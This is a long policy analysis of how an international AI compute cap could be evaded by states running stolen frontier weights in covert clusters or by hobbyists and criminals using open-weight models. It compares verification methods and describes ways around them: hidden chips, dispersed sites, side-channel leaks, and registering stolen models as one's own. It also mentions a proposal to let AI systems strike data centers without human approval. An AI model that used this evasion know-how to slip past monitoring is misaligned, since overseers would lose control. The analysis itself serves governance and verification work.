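Whitfill and Wu's formula converts a shortage of chips into a delay. F has constant returns to scale, so a project with half as much of both inputs produces half as much research effort. Once AI does all the thinking, both inputs come from chips, so a project with 1/n as much computing power takes n^λ times as long to reach any given quality of algorithms. The elasticity affects both projects' speeds but cancels out of the comparison.

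As an example, the AI Futures Project assumes that a leading laboratory at full speed would need 1.5 years to get from AI that fully automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts. The leading laboratory has thirty times the covert project's 500,000 H100e, which implies about 15 million. The table shows how long other projects would take if each began with a stolen model that could already automate programming.

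| Research compute | Times less than the leading laboratory | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 million H100e (half of an eighth of the world total) | 1.2 | 1.6 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 2.5 million (half of China's possible stock in 2029) | 6 | 2.6 years | 3.7 years | 9 years |
| 1.5 million (median covert stock before detection) | 10 | 3 years | 4.7 years | 15 years |
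| 500,000 (covert project in *AI 2040*) | 30 | 4.2 years | 8.2 years | 45 years |

According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculated that a covert project's intelligence explosion would be more than a decade away. That fits the bottom row if λ is somewhat above 0.5. The estimate depends heavily on λ, which nobody knows well. If research is hard to divide among many workers, as Trammell suspects, having few chips slows a covert project less, and it could get there several years sooner.

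These times are probably too short in one respect. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so a project with fewer chips needs better algorithms to build an equally strong model. But 500,000 H100e is still a great deal of hardware in absolute terms. If the chips ran at 30% of their rated speed for 100 days:

500,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

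This is over 200 times what Epoch AI estimates for training Kimi K2.5, and more than a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft. The project could not easily reach this much compute if it had to scatter its chips among many small hiding places. Copies of a stolen model would still run well enough at small sites, so dispersal would limit experiments and training more than the thinking those copies could do.

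A state project's speed depends as much on its starting point as on its number of chips. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the deal begins about a year before AI can fully automate programming. The group considers covert projects much more worrying if a deal begins once AI can do so. A project using weights stolen from a laboratory that had already reached that stage would skip the work of getting there, whenever the deal began.

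### Algorithms that leak and algorithms that leap

The 30-fold disadvantage assumes that both sides use similar algorithms. *AI 2040* lets legal laboratories advance mainly by adding chips and holds back progress in algorithms, because better algorithms could spread to a covert project, while chips cannot be copied and are hard to move in secret. If an inference cap left human researchers free to publish more efficient methods, those methods would help a hidden cluster run more copies of its model.

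A commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* suggests that researchers might discover a fundamentally more efficient learning method that produces superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case limits on giant data centers would achieve little. The commenter wants governments to restrict who may publish or learn about new methods, as the US has done with military radar. AI Futures Project replies that such restrictions would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant doubts the premise, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power.

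The group thinks that big advances that work on much less hardware than the frontier uses have been rare. This is a reasonable basis for forecasting the progress of human researchers, but a weaker one for a project whose researchers are hundreds of thousands of copies of a frontier model. Such a project would have every reason to look for these advances, because they would do the most to make up for its shortage of chips.

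A state might also find a covert project worthwhile without expecting it to win. The AI Futures Project concluded that cheating would not be worth trying with less than a 10% chance of success. A reader objected that slowing the US could be a goal in itself. If China signed the agreement and ran a secret project anyway, American companies would slow down even if the project failed, and China would give up only the hidden chips and whatever it lost if caught.

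## Detecting a state project and responding to it

The risk a state takes by running stolen weights depends largely on whether it signed the agreement. Other countries only have to decide how to respond to a government that never signed, since it has broken no promise. A signatory that cheats has to hide the work for years, and the others have to detect it before they can respond.

### A state that works in the open

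A government that rejects the cap has little reason to hide its data centers. Epoch AI could estimate the number of chips at Horinger from public information, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better. The government could still present the stolen model as its own, and would probably deny the theft, since admitting it would invite sanctions and help the developer find the hole in its security. Other countries might become suspicious if its models suddenly improved by several months' worth of progress.

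Proving that the weights were stolen matters less for enforcing the compute cap than it does for the developer, because an equally strong model that the state trained itself would undermine the cap just as much if it ran on the same chips.

Outsiders have few ways to slow such a project quickly. They could cut off the chips Chinese companies rent abroad, which by ChinaTalk's count make up over a third of China's computing power. Stopping chip exports would slow further growth but leave the state with the chips it already has. Beyond that, they would have to loosen the cap or attack the data centers.

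### Counting chips

A signatory can cheat by hiding chips or by using declared chips for forbidden work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based on 18 expert interviews, examines both methods. It covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, which would include a state project but little of the diffuse route.

Inspectors would start with the chips because only a few companies can make them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes using this concentration to control where the hardware goes and to change how it is designed. Chips are also easier to track than buildings, because better methods for linking distant sites let many small data centers work as one.

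Inspectors would add up what the factories produced, compare the total with the register, and look for any missing chips. If the world has 200 million H100e in 2029, an error of just 1% would leave 2 million unaccounted for, four times the stock of the covert project in *AI 2040*. Smuggled chips are already hard to count, and for chips made in China inspectors would need access to the factories. At its 2026 production rate, Huawei could hide 88,000 H100e a year by making 10% more than it reported. A state could also report working chips as broken, so inspectors would have to see the broken ones.

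Chips could also help prove their location. A chip would sign a reply to a server at a known location, and the server would time the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within a millisecond is at most 150 kilometers away. But a state that extracted the chip's secret key could sign replies from somewhere else.

### Power and heat

A large cluster is hard to hide from satellites because of its power supply and cooling. An H100 draws 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling roughly double that. A project with 500,000 H100s would need about 700 megawatts, about as much electricity as half a million Americans use on average. Newer chips use less power for the same amount of computation.

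A state could hide the cluster underground or next to a smelter that already uses hundreds of megawatts. It could also split the cluster, for example across fifty sites of 10,000 chips. Each site would need 14 megawatts, which is ordinary for a factory, and would still run copies of a stolen model well. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

### RAND's six approaches

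Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check compliance. Each could in principle be enough on its own, so a state would have to defeat all of them.

| Approach | What it could catch | What it could miss | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Undeclared programs on chips that have the features | Older chips, and backdoors from an untrusted manufacturer | Proof of which program ran; vetted designs that chipmakers adopt |
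| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Chips that nobody has tapped | Suitable taps; software that matches traffic to a job; small clusters both sides trust |
| Sensors such as power meters | More activity than the declared work explains | Fake jobs that pass a partial rerun | Sensors, tamper-proof server cases, and good estimates of the power a job needs |
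| Whistleblowers | Anything the staff know about, including hidden sites | Projects with few, loyal staff | Protection for people whose own state wants to silence them |
| Interviews with staff | Stories that contradict each other | People who lie well | Reliable lie detection |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and forbidden work at declared ones | Whatever the state guards best | Evidence that can convince third parties |

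The paper gives a plausible answer to every difficulty it identifies, but concludes that cheaters will probably be able to get around the three hardware approaches until engineers make substantial progress. It adds that inspectors may have to replace insecure chips. That would be a large job in China, where much of the stock is Huawei chips and older Nvidia ones.

Inspectors using power meters would rerun samples of the declared work to confirm that it happened, estimate how much power the declared work should have used, and compare that estimate with the meter reading. The estimate has to be accurate to reveal hidden work. If a site has 100,000 H100e and the estimate is uncertain by 10%, the state could hide work on 10,000 H100e, enough to run nearly as many agents as Anthropic reported on its internal platform in September.

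Hardware monitoring can't find a building that inspectors don't know about, so the search for hidden sites relies heavily on people. Whistleblower programs need no new technology, and *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) describes them as a promising way to uncover violations. The paper also examines past cases to learn what motivates people to report. A project is more likely to be reported if more people understand it. As a rough illustration, suppose each of them has a 0.2% chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it within five years is then about 95% with 300 such people and about 26% with 30.

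Automated research makes detection harder for inspectors. Once copies of the stolen model do most of the research, a state can run a large project with few human researchers. Technicians would still have to install and repair the chips, but they would not need to know what the chips were being used for.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but flood analysts with noise and disinformation, so human sources will become more important. AI could also help a state's security services predict where foreign intelligence officers will meet those sources.

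Nuclear arms control gives some reason for optimism. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the strongest inspection systems for nuclear weapons have had no known major failures and caught the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker earlier systems missed some violations. However, this record excludes any violations that nobody found, and the comparison only partly applies to AI. About 300 stations worldwide monitor for nuclear tests, partly by sampling the air, while a hidden AI cluster gives off little more than heat.

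*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues that several imperfect methods could cover each other's gaps. This works best if the methods fail for different reasons. But one capable, trusted security service could weaken all three methods that depend on people, by intimidating staff, coaching people for interviews and catching foreign spies.

### Recognizing stolen weights in a declared data center

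A state could also load the stolen weights into a data center that inspectors already monitor. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a company that builds verification tools, lists claims that such tools might check, including that the model a site uses for its own AI research is a specific one that has passed certain tests.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* outlines how this might work. Each operator registers the models it is allowed to run, and network taps record what goes in and out. Inspectors pick some answers at random and rerun the requests on a separate computer with the registered weights. If the answers differ, the site may have used another model. Suppose a state used a stolen model for 1% of the answers and inspectors reran 500:

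1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

That is the chance of testing at least one of the forbidden answers. Inspectors can run the test without a copy of the stolen weights because it reacts to any unregistered model.

In the design from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), the taps store no readable data, only hashes, which are short codes that change if anything in the data changes. An auditor can later demand the data behind any hash and have a separate facility check it while keeping it confidential. The operator can't substitute other data, because the hash would no longer match.

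A state could simply register the stolen model as its own. Inspectors would then have to compare the state's weights with the victim's, and neither side would want to hand over its file. Comparing hashes would not help, because changing one number in the file changes its hash. Light fine-tuning leaves most weights close to their old values, so a detailed comparison in a facility that both sides trusted would probably reveal the theft. If the state had instead trained its own model on the stolen model's answers, the weights would not match.

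Training records would help more. The MIRI draft requires approval for large training runs, so a state would find it hard to explain a new frontier model without a record. But models trained before the agreement have no such record. A state could steal the weights shortly before signing and claim it had trained the model earlier, which makes the months before an agreement the most dangerous.

Inspectors who enforce an inference cap also have to know what the model is being used for. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking totals, such as the split between training and inference, would probably not be enough. To tell research from customers' work, inspectors may have to read what the model writes. One reviewer of the AI Futures Project's plan objects that this would let governments read almost everything people do with AI, since nearly all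 business and political work might eventually pass through the monitored data centers.

### Small leaks and false alarms

Inspectors could limit how much data moves in and out of a site through unmonitored channels, such as tiny changes in power use. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that they can tolerate leaks of a few thousand bits a second. At 5,000 bits a second, a model with 70 billion weights would take over three years to move. A file the size of Kimi K3's would take much longer:

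1.56 × 10^12 bytes × 8 ÷ 5,000 bits per second ≈ 2.5 × 10^9 seconds, or about 79 years

So a state could not secretly bring stolen weights into a sealed site this way, although it might hide them in the building before the monitoring began. MIRI suggests periodically wiping the machines' memory as an additional defense. Research results are much smaller than weights, and the same channel could carry 54 megabytes a day, or roughly nine million words, which would be enough for all the ideas that hidden copies of the model produced.

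Inspectors may not need to close every gap. A signatory that wants to stay in the agreement has to avoid being caught even once, according to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which borrows a rule from cryptography. A state loses on average by cheating if the chance of detection times the penalty is larger than the gain. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty has to be more than twice what the state hopes to gain. That is hard to achieve if the state expects to get superhuman AI before anyone else.

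The rule also assumes that an alarm means cheating, which a commenter on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* doubts. If rounding made one honest answer in a thousand fail the rerun, a check of 500 answers would raise a false alarm about 39% of the time. Engineers can make inference repeatable with modest overhead, so this problem looks solvable for inference. Training is harder to check because each step depends on all the earlier ones. Inspectors could allow some mismatches, but a cheater could then avoid detection by staying within that limit.

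### How confident the *AI 2040* group is

The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project has a roughly 10% chance of succeeding, based partly on how likely it is to be caught. Members of the group think inspectors would very likely find a project with 500,000 H100e. By 2040 they would be very confident that none existed, because of better lie detectors and ways of auditing AI systems without exposing secrets. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

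The group is less certain than these numbers suggest. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that many members had different intuitions about covert projects, and calls for more work on preventing and detecting them.

Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that much of the monitoring system does not exist. By the group's own assessment, work on physical inspections, protection against side channels and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule, yet the scenario has the system running worldwide in about three years. Friedman also disputes the group's description of the system as "trustless", since each side would still have to trust the initial chip count, the monitoring devices, the rules of evidence and the other side's promise not to use inspections for spying.

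Another objection is that officials may not act on an alarm. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* notes that in the group's own list of ways the plan could fail, the monitoring mostly works, but regulators defer to companies, leaders approve risky projects because they believe in their own success, and the people in charge explain the warnings away. This seems at least as serious as the technical gaps. Evidence of a hidden project would probably be partial, and a government that had other business with the cheating state would have many reasons to wait for more.

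The governments that run the inspections are also the most likely to cheat. A participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan expects the US and Chinese governments to be able to build covert projects with more chips and better knowledge than anyone else. These governments would also know best what the inspectors look for.

### Raising security while development slows

The AI Futures Project hopes that a slowdown would give America a larger lead, but that depends on better security, ideally in place before the cap starts. On the SL5 Task Force's timetable, if a cap began in 2027, a leading state could probably steal the weights at its start.

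A slowdown would make it easier to secure the weights. During a halt, a developer would have one set of frontier weights to move into an isolated building, instead of a new set every few months, and its engineers and best model could look for weaknesses. The proposed 70/25/5 split does not mention security, so regulators would have to decide whether security work counts against the 5%. Counting it would give companies a reason to neglect it.

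Some monitoring equipment could also protect the weights. If a site were sealed well enough to leak only 5,000 bits a second through side channels, a two-terabyte file would take about a century to leak out. But attackers could also use the equipment to get in. IAPS warns that they can hide backdoors in cables, cooling and power systems before installation, and a rival's monitoring device would be an obvious place for one. Both sides would have to take the devices apart to inspect them, and limit what they could send.

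The main objection to relying on better security is that it can't recover weights already stolen. Announcing a security program before a compute cap would also give thieves a reason to act before the program takes effect. A developer could accept that a state may already have its current model and train the next one entirely inside an isolated site.

Developers could also make stolen weights less useful. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson suggests designing software and hardware together, so that the best models run very inefficiently on the chips a covert project would have. This might add months to the work of moving a model to Huawei chips, though the stolen model could do some of that work. The developer's own model would also have to run on fewer kinds of chips.

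### Lifting the cap if the rival gains

A government could promise in advance to loosen its cap if a rival got too close. A small increase might be enough. If China had 5 million H100e in 2029 and used half for research, an average large American company could match it by raising the share of its computing power used for capabilities research from 5% to about 9%. If the company also used half for research, it would have 5.6 times as much research computing power as China.

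Such a promise might discourage the theft, because much of the benefit of stealing the weights depends on the rival being capped. Loosening the cap would hardly be necessary against the covert project in *AI 2040*, which would have less research computing power than even one capped company.

But lifting the cap would defeat its purpose, because both sides would then run AI researchers as fast as they could, starting from nearly the same model, with the safety work unfinished. The rival would probably answer each increase with one of its own. Companies that wanted the cap gone would also have a strong incentive to exaggerate the rival's activity, and the public can't easily check intelligence about a secret project. A trigger for lifting the cap based on something outsiders can measure, such as the number of chips at known sites, would be harder to manipulate but would miss a well-hidden project.

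### Sabotage

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that states will sabotage any rival AI project that threatens to dominate them. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. The sabotage ranges from covertly spoiling a training run to physically attacking data centers. They think this roughly describes the current situation, in which fear of sabotage already discourages open attempts to dominate.

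According to Longterm Wiki, critics at MIRI, RAND and IAPS objected that states may not be able to see what a rival is doing, that nobody has defined which projects would justify an attack, and that sabotage could escalate into war. How much each objection matters depends on whether the state is hiding its project. Anyone can see the data centers of an open project, but bombing them would mean attacking a country that may have nuclear weapons and has broken no agreement. If the project is covert, the attacker first has to find it.

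Sabotage is less effective against a state running stolen weights than against one training its own model. A large training run has to keep thousands of chips working together for months, so small disruptions can ruin it. Copies of a finished model run on separate groups of chips, and losing one group barely affects the others. The state can also keep copies of the weights on drives in several cities, so they would survive an attack. To stop a dispersed project, an attacker would have to destroy most of the chips, which would look much more like war than sabotage.

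### Mutually assured compute destruction

*AI 2040* tries to make the threat more orderly through "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the US and China agree in advance to be vulnerable to each other. The US would build nearly all its new data centers in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centers without attacking the other's territory. Each country's chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other country.

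Davidson's main worry is that the injured side would not carry out its threat to destroy the cheater's data centers. If the US broke the agreement, China could destroy the American data centers, but the US would then destroy China's. The fear of retaliation that keeps the peace in nuclear deterrence would here protect the side that cheated.

China would fare worse than the US if the two countries destroyed each other's chips. Under the plan, the US would have 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20%, but each would also keep some chips in storage that the other could not destroy, and the US would hold 80% of those. After mutual destruction, China would go from having more than half as much computing power as the US to having a tenth as much. To stop the cheater from rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up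 most of the physical economy.

The threat also has to work very quickly. If the cheating side can finish its AI research in days, a president who waits a few days for better evidence will act too late. Davidson suggests, as a possible fix, letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centers without human approval when they detect a violation. This would solve the problem of hesitation only if detection were nearly perfect, and the false alarms described above suggest it would not be.

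The reviewer who worried about surveillance also objects that the plan lacks a clear signal to act on. Radar can detect missiles in flight, but judging whether an AI project has become dangerous would fall to a panel of experts, who often disagree. The plan has no procedure for settling such disputes short of threats between heads of state, and a country that depended less on AI might trigger the destruction simply to gain an advantage. One of the plan's creators replied that the group had debated how much structure to include, and that even a loose arrangement would significantly improve on the present. Friedman adds that hostage data centers could invite a first strike or a seizure during a false alarm, because each side would fear losing its own first.

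This threat would have another gap against a covert project running stolen weights, because the project's hidden chips would not be in Mongolia or Canada. If the two sides destroyed their declared data centers, the secret cluster would be among the largest still running until governments brought their stored chips back into use.

### Idle computing power

Davidson also thinks the plan could make an agreement's collapse much more dangerous. *AI 2040* pauses software progress around 2030 but lets companies keep building data centers. Forethought calculates from the group's figures that the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The group estimates that each tenfold increase would make a software intelligence explosion about five times faster.

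5^2 = 25 times faster in 2033, and 5^4 ≈ 600 times faster in 2040

An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Davidson compares the idle computing power to dry tinder. Companies would also have published algorithms that the agreement forbade them to use, and a cheater could adopt them all at once.

These numbers depend heavily on how well research divides among many workers. A fivefold speedup for ten times the computing power corresponds to a λ of about 0.7 in Whitfill and Wu's formula. With a λ of 0.5, the 2040 figure would be 100 times, and with 0.3 it would be only about 16 times. If research needs long experiments that more chips can't shorten, the explosion could not finish in a day.

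A cap on inference alone creates some of the same danger without any new hardware. Under the 70/25/5 split, a company that moved all its chips to capabilities research would immediately have 20 times as much computing power for that research. With a λ of 0.7, the research would go about eight times faster. Any state that stole the company's weights and had enough chips could start from the same model.

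A hidden project with the computing power of 500,000 H100 chips would probably take years, which leaves inspectors time to learn of it from a whistleblower or a spy. A government that seized its own declared data centers late in a long agreement might need only weeks or days. Letting companies build more computing power makes a hidden project less likely to keep up, but it also leaves everyone less time if the agreement collapses.

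Davidson would rather ban new data centers and chip factories and let software improve slowly. This would need better security, because software leaks to covert projects more easily than hardware does, and algorithms that only work well on very large clusters. It would also give up a safety advantage, because with more hardware developers could run bigger models whose reasoning people can still read, instead of smaller ones that think in ways people can't follow. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer but would start by letting software improve, because governments could still allow more data centers if that went badly, while few would agree to destroy the ones they already had.

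## Hobbyist and criminal use compared with the state route

Inspections, sanctions and sabotage all require a government to pressure or a large data center to find, and use by hobbyists, small firms and criminals involves neither. How much these users can weaken a cap depends on which models their machines can hold and whether they can combine what they learn.

### What small actors can run

Memory is the main limit. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes and cost under $2,500 in August 2025. At four bits per weight, it can hold at most 64 billion weights, and fewer once it also has to store conversations. Kimi K3 is more than 40 times too big for it. A hobbyist can keep part of a larger model in the computer's ordinary memory, which is much slower, but the model may then write only a word or two a second.

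In August 2025 Epoch AI found that one such card could run models as good as the best in the world 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag may be longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, expects a single RTX 5090 to match GLM 5.2, a large open-weight model, in about 18 months. GLM 5.2 was itself some months behind the frontier, so this would put a home computer almost two years behind. Osman's forecast is one practitioner's guess. Epoch used test scores, but they covered science questions, general knowledge and users' preferences, and a small model probably falls further behind on long research tasks.

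A small firm can do more with a server of eight H100s. The server has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for Kimi K2.6, which takes up about 500 gigabytes at four bits per weight. By the formula used earlier for a state's chips, the server could run about 14 agents on long tasks or 160 on medium-length ones if it were never idle. The real numbers would be lower because the formula assumes Nvidia's newer racks. The firm would be using half the computing power that the MIRI draft treaty lets anyone keep unregistered, and its model would be about as good as American models were in November 2025.

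K3 runs efficiently only on 64 or more linked chips. Sixty-four H100s cost about $2 million, but a criminal group could rent them for about $140,000 a month, at $3 an hour for each chip. A successful ransomware gang could afford that. Hijacked office computers would be a poor substitute, since each has little memory and a slow connection to the others. A hijacked cloud account would provide the right hardware until the owner noticed the charges. Little public information exists about how much AI hardware criminals control in this way.

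Many criminals would not need hardware, because they can buy K3's output from a company that hosts the model. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the price of AI output falls by about 98% a year. A host needs a cluster to run K3 efficiently, and the MIRI draft would require it to register that cluster. A government could then order the host to check its customers, but a criminal who runs the model privately would avoid those checks.

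| Who | Hardware | Largest model it can run well | Months behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | One gaming card | Under 64 billion weights | 6 to 12 on tests, perhaps over 20 on harder work |
| Small firm | Eight H100s | About a trillion weights | About 12 |
| Well-funded criminal group | 64 or more linked chips, rented | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion weights | 4 to 10 |
| State with stolen weights | 100,000 H100e or more | The newest frontier model | 0 at the time of the theft |

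The range for K3 is the general lag of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

### Why copies spread more easily than training

Separate copies of a model hardly need to communicate, because each one works on its own task. An agent that writes 35 tokens a second produces about 150 bytes a second, so an old dial-up connection could carry the text of more than 40 agents. Their operators can share finished results by email.

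In ordinary training, all the chips adjust the same weights and have to exchange and combine their adjustments before making the next ones. For a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each, every exchange involves sending two terabytes. Over a home connection of 100 megabits a second, that takes about 44 hours, and a training run needs many thousands of exchanges.

Running one copy of a large model falls between these extremes, because the chips that share the work have to exchange results for every token. K3's file would fill 49 gaming cards. If those cards were in 49 homes and every token passed through all of them, with a 50-millisecond delay each time, the model would take about two and a half seconds per token, more than 80 times slower than the 35 tokens a second that customers expect. So groups of linked chips can be anywhere in the world, but the chips in each group have to be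 close together.

### Training over the internet

Researchers have found ways to train with much less traffic between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and then the sites combine compressed versions of their changes. The largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10^23 operations to produce Covenant-72B, a model with about 73 billion weights. It performed about as well as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

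According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralized run reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even it used specialized AI chips in different places. Figures in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) put that run, Covenant-72B, at about 0.7% of the computing power used for GPT-5. The 0.1% share is lower mainly because frontier models have grown since GPT-5. Covenant-72B used about half the computing power that the MIRI draft would allow for a single training run, and about a twelfth of what Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5.

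Ordinary phones and computers would be far less useful than data centers. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan, estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, or hundreds of millions of devices. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Chinese government might just be able to enlist that many, but not secretly. At current growth rates, the world's consumer hardware would double by the mid-2030s. If it doubled sooner, the plan would limit and tax production or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI.

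Rahman, who works at MIRI, considers a more capable opponent, a well-funded developer with specialist chips at many small unregistered sites. In Rahman's simulations, this developer could exceed the draft treaty's training limit with less than $2 million of hardware, although reaching the scale of GPT-5 would cost billions. The resulting models would also be weaker than ones trained with the same computing power in a single data center. The estimates for the largest runs are very uncertain because the simulations extrapolate from much smaller experiments.

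This is a serious gap in a limit on training, but a developer that can buy and run hundreds of secret sites has little in common with a hobbyist. Small actors also have little reason to train from scratch when they can download K3 for free. They would be more likely to improve an existing model, and Rahman notes that such further training is easier to spread over many sites. In trial-and-error training, for example, separate copies of the model can attempt problems independently. Inspectors would have trouble telling this from ordinary use.

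Rahman also points out that the draft treaty measures clusters only by speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so an unregistered server could hold a larger model than 16 H100s can. Rahman would also require registration of clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. K3's file is larger than that, so no one could legally run the published version on an unregistered server, but the rule would not stop people from running smaller models.

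### Matching one state project

The covert project in *AI 2040* has 500,000 H100e. Matching it with groups just large enough to run K3 efficiently would take:

500,000 ÷ 64 ≈ 7,800 groups

The groups' chips would cost about $16 billion, and every group would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100e for unregistered clusters. If they all stayed within the limit, there would have to be 31,250 groups, each using a smaller model.

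Rodriguez and Cox's figure implies that about 1% of the world's AI computing power is outside large data centers. If that is right and the total reaches 200 million H100e in 2029, these small holdings would come to about two million H100e, or four times the covert project, not counting gaming cards. But that hardware would belong to thousands of universities, companies and individuals, who mostly have other uses for it.

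On its own, a group of 64 chips could run between 15 and 180 copies of a frontier-size model if half of the chips were kept for experiments. With all 64 chips training at 30% of their rated speed, it would need about a year and eight months to reach the draft treaty's limit for a single training run, and almost ten years to train a model like Kimi K2.5.

A small group's prospects look even worse under the formula that Whitfill and Wu use for research speed. Even with λ at 0.3, the value in the earlier table that most favors small projects, a group of 64 would need about 60 years to do research that the leading laboratory in the *AI 2040* comparison would finish in 1.5 years. With λ at 0.5, it would need more than 700 years. Nobody has tested the formula over such a wide range, but the result would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more before a single group threatened the cap.

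Gaming graphics cards could matter more to a state than to hobbyists or criminals. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* estimates that a well-resourced effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of consumer cards over ten years. News reports describe Chinese workshops that already add memory to such cards or rebuild them for data centers. A million cards as fast as the RTX 4090 would have about as much raw computing power as 84,000 H100s. Their slow links and limited memory per card would make them awkward to use, but a state could run many small models on them and save its better chips for the stolen model.

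### The two routes side by side

| | State route | Diffuse route |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the model | The newest frontier model, at least at first | Open-weight models, at least several months behind |
| Computing power under one actor's control | Hundreds of thousands of H100e | From one gaming card to perhaps a few hundred H100e |
| Combining results | One organization directs all the copies | Strangers have to share their work and trust each other |
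| Main harm | Rapid AI research outside the cap | Hacking, fraud and other misuse |
| Visibility | Large sites or many staff | Tiny sites among millions of ordinary computers |
| Reversibility | The government can agree to stop, or others can destroy its chips | Nobody can recall a published file |

Small groups could make up for some of their weakness by working together. Volunteers who have never met already write much of the world's software, and research results are easy to send. Thousands of independent groups would also try more varied ideas than many copies of one model, which tend to make the same mistakes. But under a ban on AI research, these groups could not work in public as open-source programmers do. An informer who joined the network could read everything in it, and a saboteur could add false results that others would have to use their own chips to check. Even without informers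 or saboteurs, the network could not run an experiment that needs more than a few hundred linked chips.

A network that solved these problems would need leaders, money and rules about whom to admit, which would make it much easier for police to find and break up.

### Misuse needs far less hardware

One copy of a good enough model can do serious damage, because hacking and fraud don't take thousands of agents. Woodward and Rogoyski describe tests of K3's hacking skills that the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart ran in July. One test was a simulated company network with 32 steps between the entry point and the goal, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven.

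In another test, the models had to turn 41 recent flaws in a widely used piece of browser software into working attacks. The strongest closed models gained full control in about 20 cases on average, while K3 did so in none.

A criminal can try the simpler kind of attack again and again. If each attempt on a weakly defended network has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is:

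1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

In March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that one full attempt at a similar simulated attack costs about £65. Real networks are harder to attack because defenders may notice the early failures, and the agency found that current models are noisy and fairly easy to detect. Still, the low cost suggests that being some months behind the frontier protects potential victims much less than it holds back a research program.

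Attackers who use open-weight models also avoid the developer's supervision. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's Claude programming agent to attack about 30 organizations, and the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the attackers were using its service, which would not have been the case with an open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski also report that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests.

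An inference cap would prevent almost none of this. Criminals who run a few copies of K3 are breaking hacking laws, but they use too little computing power for a cap to affect them. Governments would have more effect by controlling which models developers publish. The *AI 2040* plan would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030, though it would not try to remove existing ones from people's computers.

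Astral Codex Ten calls the ban on open-weight models a real drawback of the plan, but suggests that companies might have stopped publishing them by 2030 anyway. The latest ones cost more than $100 million to train, and companies would probably not give away one that cost $10 billion. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a ban in China would work much better than an American one. However, Astral Codex Ten also estimated in 2026 that open-weight models would match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months, years before the plan's ban would begin.

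### Finding and stopping each

Sixty-four H100s and their cooling draw about 90 kilowatts, which is normal for a commercial building. Satellites would not pick them out, and a gaming card running the stolen model at home is no easier to find than any other gaming card. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records and informers.

Informers would probably report hobbyist and criminal groups more often than a state project, but each report on a state project could expose far more chips. Suppose again that everyone who knows about a secret project has a 0.2% chance of reporting it in any year. If two people knew about each of the 7,800 groups, there would be about 31 reports a year, but each might expose only one group's 64 chips. If 300 people knew about a state project, there would be a report every year or two, and that report could expose all 500,000 chips.

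Governments also have more power over their own residents than over each other. Rahman rates both a chip registry with location checks and a whistleblower reward program as highly effective against private groups that secretly spread out a training run. Against a state, Rahman rates the registry moderately effective and the whistleblower program weak. Courts and police can therefore act against the larger private clusters, but they can do much less about the millions of computers that can run a small model. Trying would require the intrusive monitoring of private life that the plan's critics fear.

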